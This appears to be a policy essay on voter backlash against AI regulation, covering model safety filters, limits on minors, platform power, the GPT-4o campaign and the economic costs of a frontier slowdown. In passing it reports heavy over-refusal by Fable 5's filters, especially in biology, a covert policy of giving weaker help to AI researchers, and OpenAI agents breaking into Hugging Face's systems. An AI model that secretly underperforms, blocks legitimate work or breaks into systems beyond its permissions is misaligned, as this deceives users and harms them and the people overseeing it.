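Safety duties can also make a product less useful without removing it from the market. The filters that screen a model's questions and answers make mistakes, which mostly affect innocent people because they ask nearly all the questions. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 of these and wrongly flags one in 200 harmless requests will stop about 50,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 500 for every dangerous one.

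Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to stop requests that are probably harmless but close to a dangerous subject, so that someone who slips slightly past the boundary still gets nothing harmful. The company calls this a safety margin and says Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. When a filter stops a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers it instead.

How often this happens depends on the user's work. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, relayed Anthropic's early figure that Fable 5's filters sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found the model refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. It flagged ordinary science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The figures could both be right, because long tasks give a filter many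 chances to make a mistake and the test contains far more science than everyday use does.

Narrower filters do much better. The 2025 filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic.

Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August it retrained the filter, which cut the number of questions switched to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The company still advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, which are among the uses that might benefit the public most.

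The filters also cause smaller irritations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they read files and search results as well as the user's messages, so something the user never typed can set them off. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if it refuses before writing any of the answer. It says this discourages organised attacks on the filters and that it makes the fewest mistakes in these categories, but a doctor charged for a harmless question that was refused will probably still be annoyed.

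No American frontier law required any of these filters. Anthropic chose most of them itself, and says that without filters in biology it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The cybersecurity filter it added in June is an exception, because it helped get the export controls lifted. Anthropic admits that this filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A power to block releases would probably lead to more filters of this kind, because a company would rather inconvenience some programmers than lose a whole model over one embarrassing jailbreak.

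Users can also object fiercely to limits that companies set without government involvement. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give weaker help to people developing advanced AI models, without telling them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic kept the limits but apologised within two days and agreed to make them visible, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

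### Chatbot limits for minors and school bans

Rules on who may use AI affect people much more directly, most clearly in the case of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. Since January 2026, a California law has required their operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexual material away from these users. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might effectively ban minors from using chatbots entirely.

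In late November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than California law required. The company chose to do this while families were suing over the deaths of teenagers who had used the service. Some young users were distraught about losing characters they had talked to for months, but they were too young to vote, and the parents who testified to the Senate that September wanted stronger rules.

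Limits on minors can affect adults too, because companies have to determine who is a minor. OpenAI began estimating the age of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Adults mistaken for teenagers get a restricted version until they prove their age, for instance with a selfie. Britain's experience with age checks suggests that most people will accept them if they approve of the purpose and don't face them too often.

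School bans take AI away from even more people at once. In September 2026 Education Week reported that New York City, the largest school district in the United States, had banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles, the second largest, had announced a moratorium for all students. Both decisions are too recent to show how people will react over time, and schools have little control over what students use at home.

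New York had tried something similar in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices. It lifted the ban four months later, when its chancellor said it had come from a "knee-jerk" fear. Teachers and technology enthusiasts had criticised the ban, but parents hadn't revolted. Many parents dislike a chatbot doing their child's homework, so they may welcome a school ban.

### Would voters tell these rules apart?

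Voters probably couldn't explain the difference between a frontier rule and a rule on use, but mostly they won't need to in order to see why they lost access. A teenager locked out of a chatbot knows that the reason is their age, and a student knows that the school banned AI. Neither has any reason to think of a law about catastrophic risk, which most voters have probably never heard of.

Users are more likely to be confused about the cause when a model refuses a question or a launch is late, since any of several laws might be responsible, or none. When Fable 5 passes a question to a weaker model, users see a notice that the model has changed. The notice would look much the same if a regulator had required the filter that triggers the switch, and most users would blame Anthropic either way. This confusion protects legislators from blame, but it also lets a company blame a law for its own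 decision, as Vestager suspected Apple of doing.

Voters may not learn much from publicity alone. In February 2026 Anthropic was in a well-publicised dispute with the Pentagon over whether the military could use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey from a technology think tank, found that 56 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. People who missed a story like that are unlikely to know whether a model was withdrawn because of export law or an AI safety law. If they lose a product they care about, they will be satisfied with the explanation that the government banned it.

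The two kinds of rule would be hardest to separate if Congress put them in the same bill. An adult who resented having to show ID to use a chatbot could then correctly blame the legislators who voted for it. A challenger could use the ID check to campaign against the whole law, even if its frontier rules had never burdened any voter.

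## Could AI companies turn their users against regulation?

A company that stands to lose from a law can tell its customers whom to blame. Uber held off a limit on its growth in New York this way in 2015. AI companies can reach many more people than Uber could, and some of those people are strongly attached to particular models. But attached users have so far directed their anger mostly at the companies, and most frequent users of AI want more regulation of it. An AI company might mobilise users against a rule that took away something they relied on, but it would find that much harder with a rule that required it to publish reports.

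### Platform power

Platform power is the political influence a company gains because many consumers depend on its service and would resent losing it. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) developed the idea in *Are We All Amazon Primed* because the usual explanations of business influence didn't seem to fit companies like Google and Facebook. Those explanations are that companies lobby and donate to campaigns, and that politicians fear companies will move jobs and investment elsewhere. Google and Facebook did lobby, but they employed relatively few people, and nobody expected a regulation to make them stop investing in their own services. Culpepper and Thelen argued that politicians were more afraid of the voters who used those services. This fear can protect a company that hasn't lobbied at all, since few politicians want to disrupt a service their constituents use every day.

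The company needs its users to like it as well as depend on it. Most people depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are happy for the government to regulate it. Many people love Lego but could manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen thought that people both liked and depended on Amazon and Google. In a 2018 survey they cite, 74 per cent of people trusted technology companies to do what is right, more than trusted any other industry.

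People's goodwill towards a company can disappear when they realise its interests conflict with their own. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies, and the resulting anger helped strengthen the privacy law that European legislators were drafting. People can also start to think as citizens instead of consumers. When Uber came to Denmark, the country's largest union paid for comic videos about how the service undermined the taxes that fund public services such as nursing homes. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber pulled out in 2017.

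Users also have to be able to vote where the rules are made. Airbnb has often lost to city governments because its guests live elsewhere. Independent regulators don't need votes at all. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service in India and urged people to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company.

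Culpepper and Thelen chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it. The theory is also hard to refute, because whenever a popular company loses, someone can say that its alliance with consumers must have broken down.

### Uber in New York and California

In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill that would have limited fleet growth at companies like Uber to 1 per cent a year. Fortune (2015) reported that about 20,000 of New York's 60,000 for-hire vehicles were Ubers, so the company could have added about 200 cars a year. Uber put a "De Blasio's Uber" option in its app to show customers the delays it said the bill would cause. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Uber asked them in an accompanying message to email the mayor and the City Council. Uber also offered free rides to protests and recruited celebrities, according to Quartz.

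De Blasio gave in the day before the planned vote. The city settled for a four-month study of traffic congestion, according to *De Blasio Drops Plan to Cap Uber's Growth, For Now* (Mays, 2015). The City Council did pass a cap in August 2018, but by then New York had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles.

This precedent suggests that people may fight for a product they don't have yet. The cap was more like an enforced slowdown than a ban, since it would have left every existing car on the road. Uber showed people the future loss at the moment they wanted a ride. An AI company could try the same by listing features that a slowdown would delay, although a longer wait for a car is easier to imagine than a model nobody has built.

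Uber took its case to California's voters after a 2019 state law required it to treat many of its drivers as employees. Uber and Lyft threatened to shut down in the state and joined several delivery companies in backing Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted them from the law. They promoted the measure to customers in their apps, and Uber released a study predicting that fares would rise by 25 to 100 per cent without it. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen described how Uber used its app to dare politicians to alienate their own constituents.

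Proposition 22 passed in November 2020 with 58.6 per cent of the vote. The companies had spent more than $205 million, about $20 for every vote they won, while their opponents had around $19 million, so we can't tell from the result how much riders' loyalty mattered compared with advertising.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

On 5 March 2024 members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to bar TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it within about six months. A day later TikTok began sending users a notice warning of a "total ban" and urging them to call Congress. Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported that calls flooded congressional offices.

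On 7 March the committee considering the bill approved it by 50 votes to 0. According to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024), the unusual unanimity reflected how angry some members were about the campaign. The China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) accused TikTok of misrepresenting the bill as a ban. A congressional staffer quoted by The Star (2024) called the message "straight-up disinformation". Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* quoted the committee's chair as saying the calls "only exposed the degree in which TikTok can manipulate and target a message".

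The calls didn't win over any member of the committee. The full House passed the bill 352 to 65 the following week, and it became law in April. The campaign may not have lost TikTok many votes, because the bill already had sponsors from both parties and the White House had indicated that President Biden would sign it.

TikTok's users later kept the app without a flood of calls. It went dark for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's theory fairly well. An elected politician protected an app he thought his voters liked, whereas legislators who felt bullied by the company had acted against it.

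An AI company that organised a similar campaign would face the same accusation of manipulation, probably in a stronger form, because many people already worry that AI will manipulate them. It would also have to avoid exaggerating the threat to its product. TikTok really could have disappeared from app stores, but a chatbot company that warned of a ban because Congress wanted it to publish safety reports would be misleading its users.

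### Do people depend on AI companies in the same way?

More than a billion people use AI. Most of them live outside the United States and can't vote for Congress, which puts AI developers partly in Airbnb's position. But there are enough American users to worry politicians. In December 2025, half of Americans said they used AI tools at least once a week (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*).

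AI companies have less goodwill than Google and Amazon had in 2018. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. Trust in AI peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, even as people used AI more. In this respect AI companies are starting to resemble electricity companies, which people use constantly but feel no urge to defend.

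Chatbot users can also usually take their questions to a rival, without the loss of followers that comes with leaving TikTok. Switching is harder for people who have spent months adapting to one model, but it is still much easier than doing without AI. If officials blocked a single model, its maker's competitors would gain customers and have little reason to join a campaign against the order. An enforced slowdown or pause would remove this protection against a backlash because it would bind all the leading developers at once, though users could still keep the models they already had.

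The companies don't agree about regulation either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and supports a power to block unsafe models under the right procedures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Brockman backed away after intense criticism. When companies favour restraint, users who dislike it may turn on the companies, as some subscribers did in September 2026 when they sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

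### The campaign to save GPT-4o

The best evidence of how strongly people can feel about a model comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which many users loved for its warm, chatty style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users filled Sam Altman's online question session with demands to bring it back, and within days paying customers could choose it again. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) calls this the only victory of the campaign to save GPT-4o.

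In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and didn't let free users choose GPT-4o. The figure probably did understate how many people would have liked to use it. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI removed the model anyway and had not reversed the decision by October.

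The table shows how many people took part in different ways. The number of accounts comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of posts on the social network X, and the other figures come from 量子位.

| Form of protest | People or accounts |
|---|---|
| Signed the main petition, April 2025 to October 2026 | 23,930 |
| Posted under the campaign's hashtag, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 |
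| Signed a petition asking OpenAI to release the model for research | 472 |
| Attended a vigil at OpenAI's headquarters, February 2026 | Just over 30 |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1 per cent would be around 800,000 people. The petition's signatures came to about 3 per cent of that 800,000, and hardly anyone went to the vigil in San Francisco. A few days later, about as many people protested outside the same building over OpenAI's work with the military, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

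The campaign looked much bigger online. Wu's 6,270 accounts wrote 61,846 posts, about ten each, which drew more than 58 million views. A legislator who judged the movement by how often it appeared online could easily have mistaken it for a mass revolt.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o while others felt close to it as a companion. Their separate complaints became a collective protest largely because OpenAI had taken away their choice. OpenAI said that paying users had wanted more time to adapt, which suggests something similar. A government order that gave users notice might therefore cause less anger than one that took effect overnight, like the order against Fable 5.

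It is less clear that these users would oppose regulation. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a demand in Wu's study, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 per cent in which they asked for access to the model. A law could give them some of this, for instance by requiring notice before a company withdraws a model. But in 21 per cent, users objected to changes in how the model behaved, including OpenAI's practice of moving emotional conversations to a different model for safety. The same people would probably oppose a regulator that required such a practice. These percentages are approximate because Wu sorted the posts with a language model and hasn't finished checking its accuracy.

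Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that once people are attached to a model, even changes made for safety become politically difficult. In 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o disappeared, 78 per cent of those in Japanese expressed attachment, compared with 38 per cent of those in English. The sample is small, and people who post within two days are likely to be the most upset. If Naito is right, though, delay makes regulation harder even if the industry doesn't grow, because a fairly small number of users can become more attached in the meantime. Callander's list of an industry's sources of power does not include this attachment.

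### What frequent users think of regulation

Most people who use AI a lot don't share the industry's objections to regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October survey from a progressive polling project, found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. More regulation was also favoured by 62 per cent of frequent users, 57 per cent of people who said they love the technology, and 61 per cent of Republicans.

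Forty per cent of the frequent users felt more hopeful than anxious about AI, while 26 per cent felt more anxious. Culpepper and Thelen seem wrong, in this case, to have assumed that people who enjoy a service will generally be wary of regulating it.

Americans also don't want to leave regulation to the AI companies. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21 per cent chose AI companies, compared with 48 per cent who chose independent experts. In a 2018 survey about false information online, which Culpepper and Thelen cite, 56 per cent wanted technology companies to restrict it and only 39 per cent wanted the government to. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but people trusted technology companies more then than they trust AI companies now.

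People who want more regulation in general may still oppose a particular rule. A frequent user might be thinking of deepfakes or children's chatbots, and still be furious if the government took away their favourite model. Similarly, Milan's drivers supported cutting emissions but didn't support a ban on their own cars. The survey is good evidence that a company would have to change its users' minds before it could mobilise them, but weaker evidence of how those users would react to a pause.

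### Smaller groups with more to lose

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, so that anyone can download and run it on their own computers. Programmers and small companies rely on these open-weight models because they can modify them, keep their data private and avoid depending on a provider that might withdraw the service. Disclosure laws barely affect their use of these models.

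A power to block releases could affect programmers who use open-weight models more than anyone. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and on, but no company can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Users can also remove the safety filters from their own copies. Officials with doubts about an open-weight model would have to stop it before its release, and they would have good reason to be stricter because they couldn't correct a mistake later. Programmers would keep the models they had already downloaded but might never get the next ones.

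These programmers have expertise, business interests and allies among investors, so they could lobby effectively. Open-weight developers were among the critics of SB 1047, partly because early versions of the bill required developers to be able to shut their models down. In Wilson's terms, their involvement would push the fight towards interest-group politics. But they would struggle to win over the wider public. Even in the campaign for GPT-4o, where open weights would have solved the problem permanently, only 3.5 per cent of the posts that made a demand asked for independent use or long-term preservation of the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to make their own replacements.

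Users of companion chatbots can lose something more personal. Naito compares the GPT-4o protests with those of 2023 by users of Replika, a companion app, who felt that new content rules had disrupted their relationship with the chatbot. Most companion apps are more likely to be affected by rules on use, especially those protecting minors, than by frontier rules. But some people treat a general-purpose model as a companion. 量子位 mentions autistic users who relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words, and who may not find a newer model with better test scores an adequate replacement.

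Users grieving for a model would find it hard to attract wide sympathy. In Wu's study, about 13 per cent of the posts that made a demand objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional. Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that the same model manipulated people emotionally during long conversations. Legislators who heard from grieving users might well hear from these families too.

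Even if everyone who signed the main GPT-4o petition were American, they would average only about 55 per congressional district. The British petition against online age checks had 23 times as many signatures and still failed. As Olson would expect, a group as small as the GPT-4o signers can win if its members care enough and nobody else does, but a legislator can often satisfy it with an exemption or a longer notice period. Satisfying half the district that way would be much harder.

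## What would a slowdown or pause cost ordinary households?

Disclosure rules take up some of a developer's staff time, which its customers are unlikely to notice. An enforced slowdown or pause limits what the developer may build, so it affects far more than the compliance department. A company that trains fewer models needs fewer chips and data centres. Its suppliers lose sales, their shareholders lose savings, and everyone waits longer for whatever the missing models would have done. Households would notice some of these losses immediately and might never learn of others.

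### The proposals to slow down

Until September 2026, most calls for a slowdown came from outside the leading companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

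His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

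Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea. On 29 September he and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

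On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listing five things a federal law should contain. Three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) belong to the two lightest levels of strictness. The other two, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader limit on the pace of frontier AI, would be enforced slowdowns. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Amodei meant the list as a minimum and wanted states to be free to go further in most areas.

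Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal, because it thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The proposals range from a delay of a year or two to one long enough to affect a person's whole career, and the cost to households would depend on the length.

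### What households have invested in AI

Gallup found in 2025 that 62 per cent of American adults owned shares, directly or through a fund or retirement account. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58 per cent of families did. The typical family that owned shares held about $52,000 worth, and the richest tenth of households owned nearly nine-tenths of all shares by value. A fall in share prices therefore affects most households, but the richest tenth bear most of the losses.

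Many of these families are invested in AI companies without having chosen to be. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many retirement funds copy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had sold shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay, so savers were exposed to them mainly through their suppliers and the big technology companies that own stakes in them.

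The essay appeared on a Saturday, so trading on the following Monday gives a rough idea of what investors thought a slowdown would do. The table compares that day with 5 November, the worst day of the autumn. The September figures for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are from the morning, and the others are from the end of the day.

| | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite index | −0.56% | −5.5% |
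| Nvidia | −3.3% | −9% |
| Advanced Micro Devices | −4% | −17% |
| Amazon | −1.6% | −2.2% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | −3.6% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | −2.2% |

The figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

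One day in September, chipmakers' shares fell while those of some of their biggest customers rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slows, companies like Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have, so their spending would fall while their revenue kept growing. A fund that owns both chipmakers and their customers would lose less than one might expect from the headlines about Nvidia. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48 per cent that day, a loss of about $250 for a family with $52,000 in an index fund.

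Even that small loss can't all be due to the essay. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel because of war in the Middle East, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October, so the call for a slowdown did no lasting damage to the index. But the call may not have convinced investors that a slowdown was coming. Luria doubted that the companies meant it, since none had announced a halt to training.

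### What the November fall says about regulation

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and two days later the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. Fox Business reported the fall under the headline *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026). But most of the regulation that investors feared had little to do with rules on frontier AI. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026) mentioned government-ordered pauses on new data centres and closer scrutiny of the construction boom. A strategist quoted by The Straits Times stressed the governorships that Democrats had won, which matter more for building permits than for rules on training AI models. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses threatened about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity due in 2028.

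The market was also falling before anyone voted. By 5 November the Nasdaq was down nearly 12 per cent from its October record, and more than half of that loss came before that day's crash. Higher interest rates had made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow, and investors had begun to doubt that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. Two of these companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value in a month.

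The fall is better evidence of how much savers could lose than of what a frontier rule would cost them. A pause would reduce demand for data centres, while a ban on building them would reduce supply, but either could hurt the same suppliers. The big customers' shares also fell on 5 November, which casts some doubt on Luria's theory that these companies would gain. But a ban on building would also prevent them from serving more users with their existing models, whereas a pause in training would not.

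As a rough calculation, suppose chipmakers and other suppliers make up 15 per cent of an index fund, and a pause halves their value without affecting the rest of the fund. The fund would lose 7.5 per cent, or $3,900 for a family with $52,000 invested. For comparison, Milan's drivers reported a median loss of €3,750 from the car ban, and many of them changed their votes.

The two losses may feel different, though. A driver had to replace the car within months, while a 40-year-old with a retirement fund has decades to recover. People about to retire have the most reason to be angry, because they may have to sell shares while prices are low. Around four in ten households own no shares, so they would lose nothing this way.

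### Growth and jobs

Households that own no shares could still lose work or income. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent.

That figure overstates the cost of a slowdown. It includes ordinary computers and software as well as AI, and much of the equipment came from abroad, so buying less of it would also have reduced imports. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. He thought, very roughly, that this could have made up about half of the loss.

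Falling share prices can also slow the economy, because people who feel poorer spend less. Economists often estimate that households cut their yearly spending by two to five cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a lasting loss of $2.5 trillion would reduce spending by $75 billion a year, or about 0.25 per cent of the American economy. The effect would be smaller than this, since foreigners own some of the shares and rich households cut their spending less for each dollar they lose.

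A slowdown in training might not reduce investment much. Developers would still need chips to answer customers' questions, and Amodei expects that even with pacing, "Progress will still seem fast". The analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, their competitors would use the time to catch up. That may be true if only two companies slowed down voluntarily, but a law that bound every American developer would leave only foreign ones free to catch up. A pause of many years would threaten investment more, because companies would have little reason to build data centres for models they weren't allowed to train.

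The long-run cost depends on how much AI adds to growth. If AI raises income growth by g percentage points a year, and a pause delays this by T years, a household with income Y is poorer in each later year by roughly

loss = Y × (g / 100) × T

A typical American household earns about $84,000 a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth once most companies had adopted it. If wages rose in line with productivity, a one-year delay would cost the household $1,260 a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. At that rate, the same delay would cost about $55 a year. Today's models can do far more than those of 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. Amodei would expect the true figure to be higher than either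 estimate.

The household's pay in this example still rises, but more slowly than it would without the rule, and nobody tells the household how much more it would have earned. Slow growth is therefore a weak cause of backlash by the test of visibility, unless it turns into a recession. Layoffs are much easier to see. An electrician who loses a job when a company cancels a data centre can name the employer and perhaps the law, and the construction trades have unions to complain on their behalf.

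Some workers would gain from slower automation. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said his main concern about AI was the possible loss of jobs, including his own. A pause might give people like him several more years of wages, or more time to train for other work. But someone who kept a job because of a pause would find it as hard to know that as someone who missed a raise because of one. Supporters of a pause would have to tell workers that it was protecting them. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect the workforce.

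### Medicine and better products

Medical research is probably the most valuable thing a pause could delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he feels strongly about delays because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of one or two years would be terrible for some families. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so delaying a complete cure by a year would mean up to that many more deaths in the United States alone.

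This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. New drugs would still have to go through years of patient trials, which a faster model doesn't shorten much, and researchers could keep using existing models. The effect also depends on what the law covers. Most specialised biology models have used far less computing than the 10^26 operations at which American frontier laws start to apply, so a pause that kept this threshold would probably spare them. It would stop development of the larger general-purpose models that plan experiments and write code.

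Patients have protested against delays to drugs they could name, though few people would miss a drug that no one has discovered. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments. They knew which drugs they wanted and that officials were delaying them, and the agency soon widened access. If a developer announced that its blocked model had designed a promising cancer treatment, patients might organise against the block in the same way. A power to block releases may therefore provoke more of this kind of protest than a pause on training, because under a pause the model that could have designed the treatment would never exist.

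Ordinary consumers have less to lose. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to go without generative AI for a month, and the average answer among users was $98. With 82 million users, this came to about $97 billion in 2024, most of which doesn't appear in economic statistics because people used the tools cheaply or for free. The figure must be higher now that the models are better and more people use them.

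A pause wouldn't take away that $97 billion, because users would keep the models they had and lose only the improvement. If a new generation of models made AI 20 per cent more valuable to them, missing it for a year would cost the average user about $235. That is far more than the few cents a month that disclosure rules might add to a subscription, but it wouldn't appear on a bill. People who pay for a subscription partly because they expect it to keep improving are the most likely to notice, and a few of them have already gone to court.

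### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

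Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less, and the subscribers argue that this covers agreements to improve products more slowly as well as agreements on prices. Regulators have used the same reasoning before. In 1969 the American carmakers settled a Justice Department case accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing to limit how well they cleaned diesel exhaust.

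The subscribers first have to prove that there was an agreement. Their main evidence is that the other three leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay the day it came out. But companies can support the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and Luria's remark that nobody had stopped training would help the defence. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, which suggests that the companies knew the legal risk and hadn't yet made a deal. However, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

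The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which means estimating the value of models that don't exist. A judge would have to approve the proposed class before the four subscribers could represent millions. When the Associated Press reported on the case the day after it was filed, the companies hadn't commented and no judge had ruled on any of the claims.

The subscribers suing the companies say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. If Congress ordered a slowdown, the subscribers would lose most of their case because the companies would be obeying a law. But Congress may be unwilling to let the companies arrange a slowdown themselves. Huamani quotes Senator Hawley, who sponsors one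 of the strictest frontier bills, as saying "there is no world" in which he would give them an exemption.

### Who would get the blame?

A falling retirement account is the most visible of these losses, and politicians have already tried to tell voters whom to blame for one. Political Wire's *Trump Blames Voters for Stock Market Rout* (2026) reports that on the evening of 5 November, Trump wrote that the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday". Berkowitz's *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout* (2026) reported that he was blaming the voters themselves. Trump also pointed directly to 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many Americans have through their employers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Trump Blames Democrats for 401(k) Losses After Wall Street Sell-Off* (2026). Newsweek thought he had a point in this instance.

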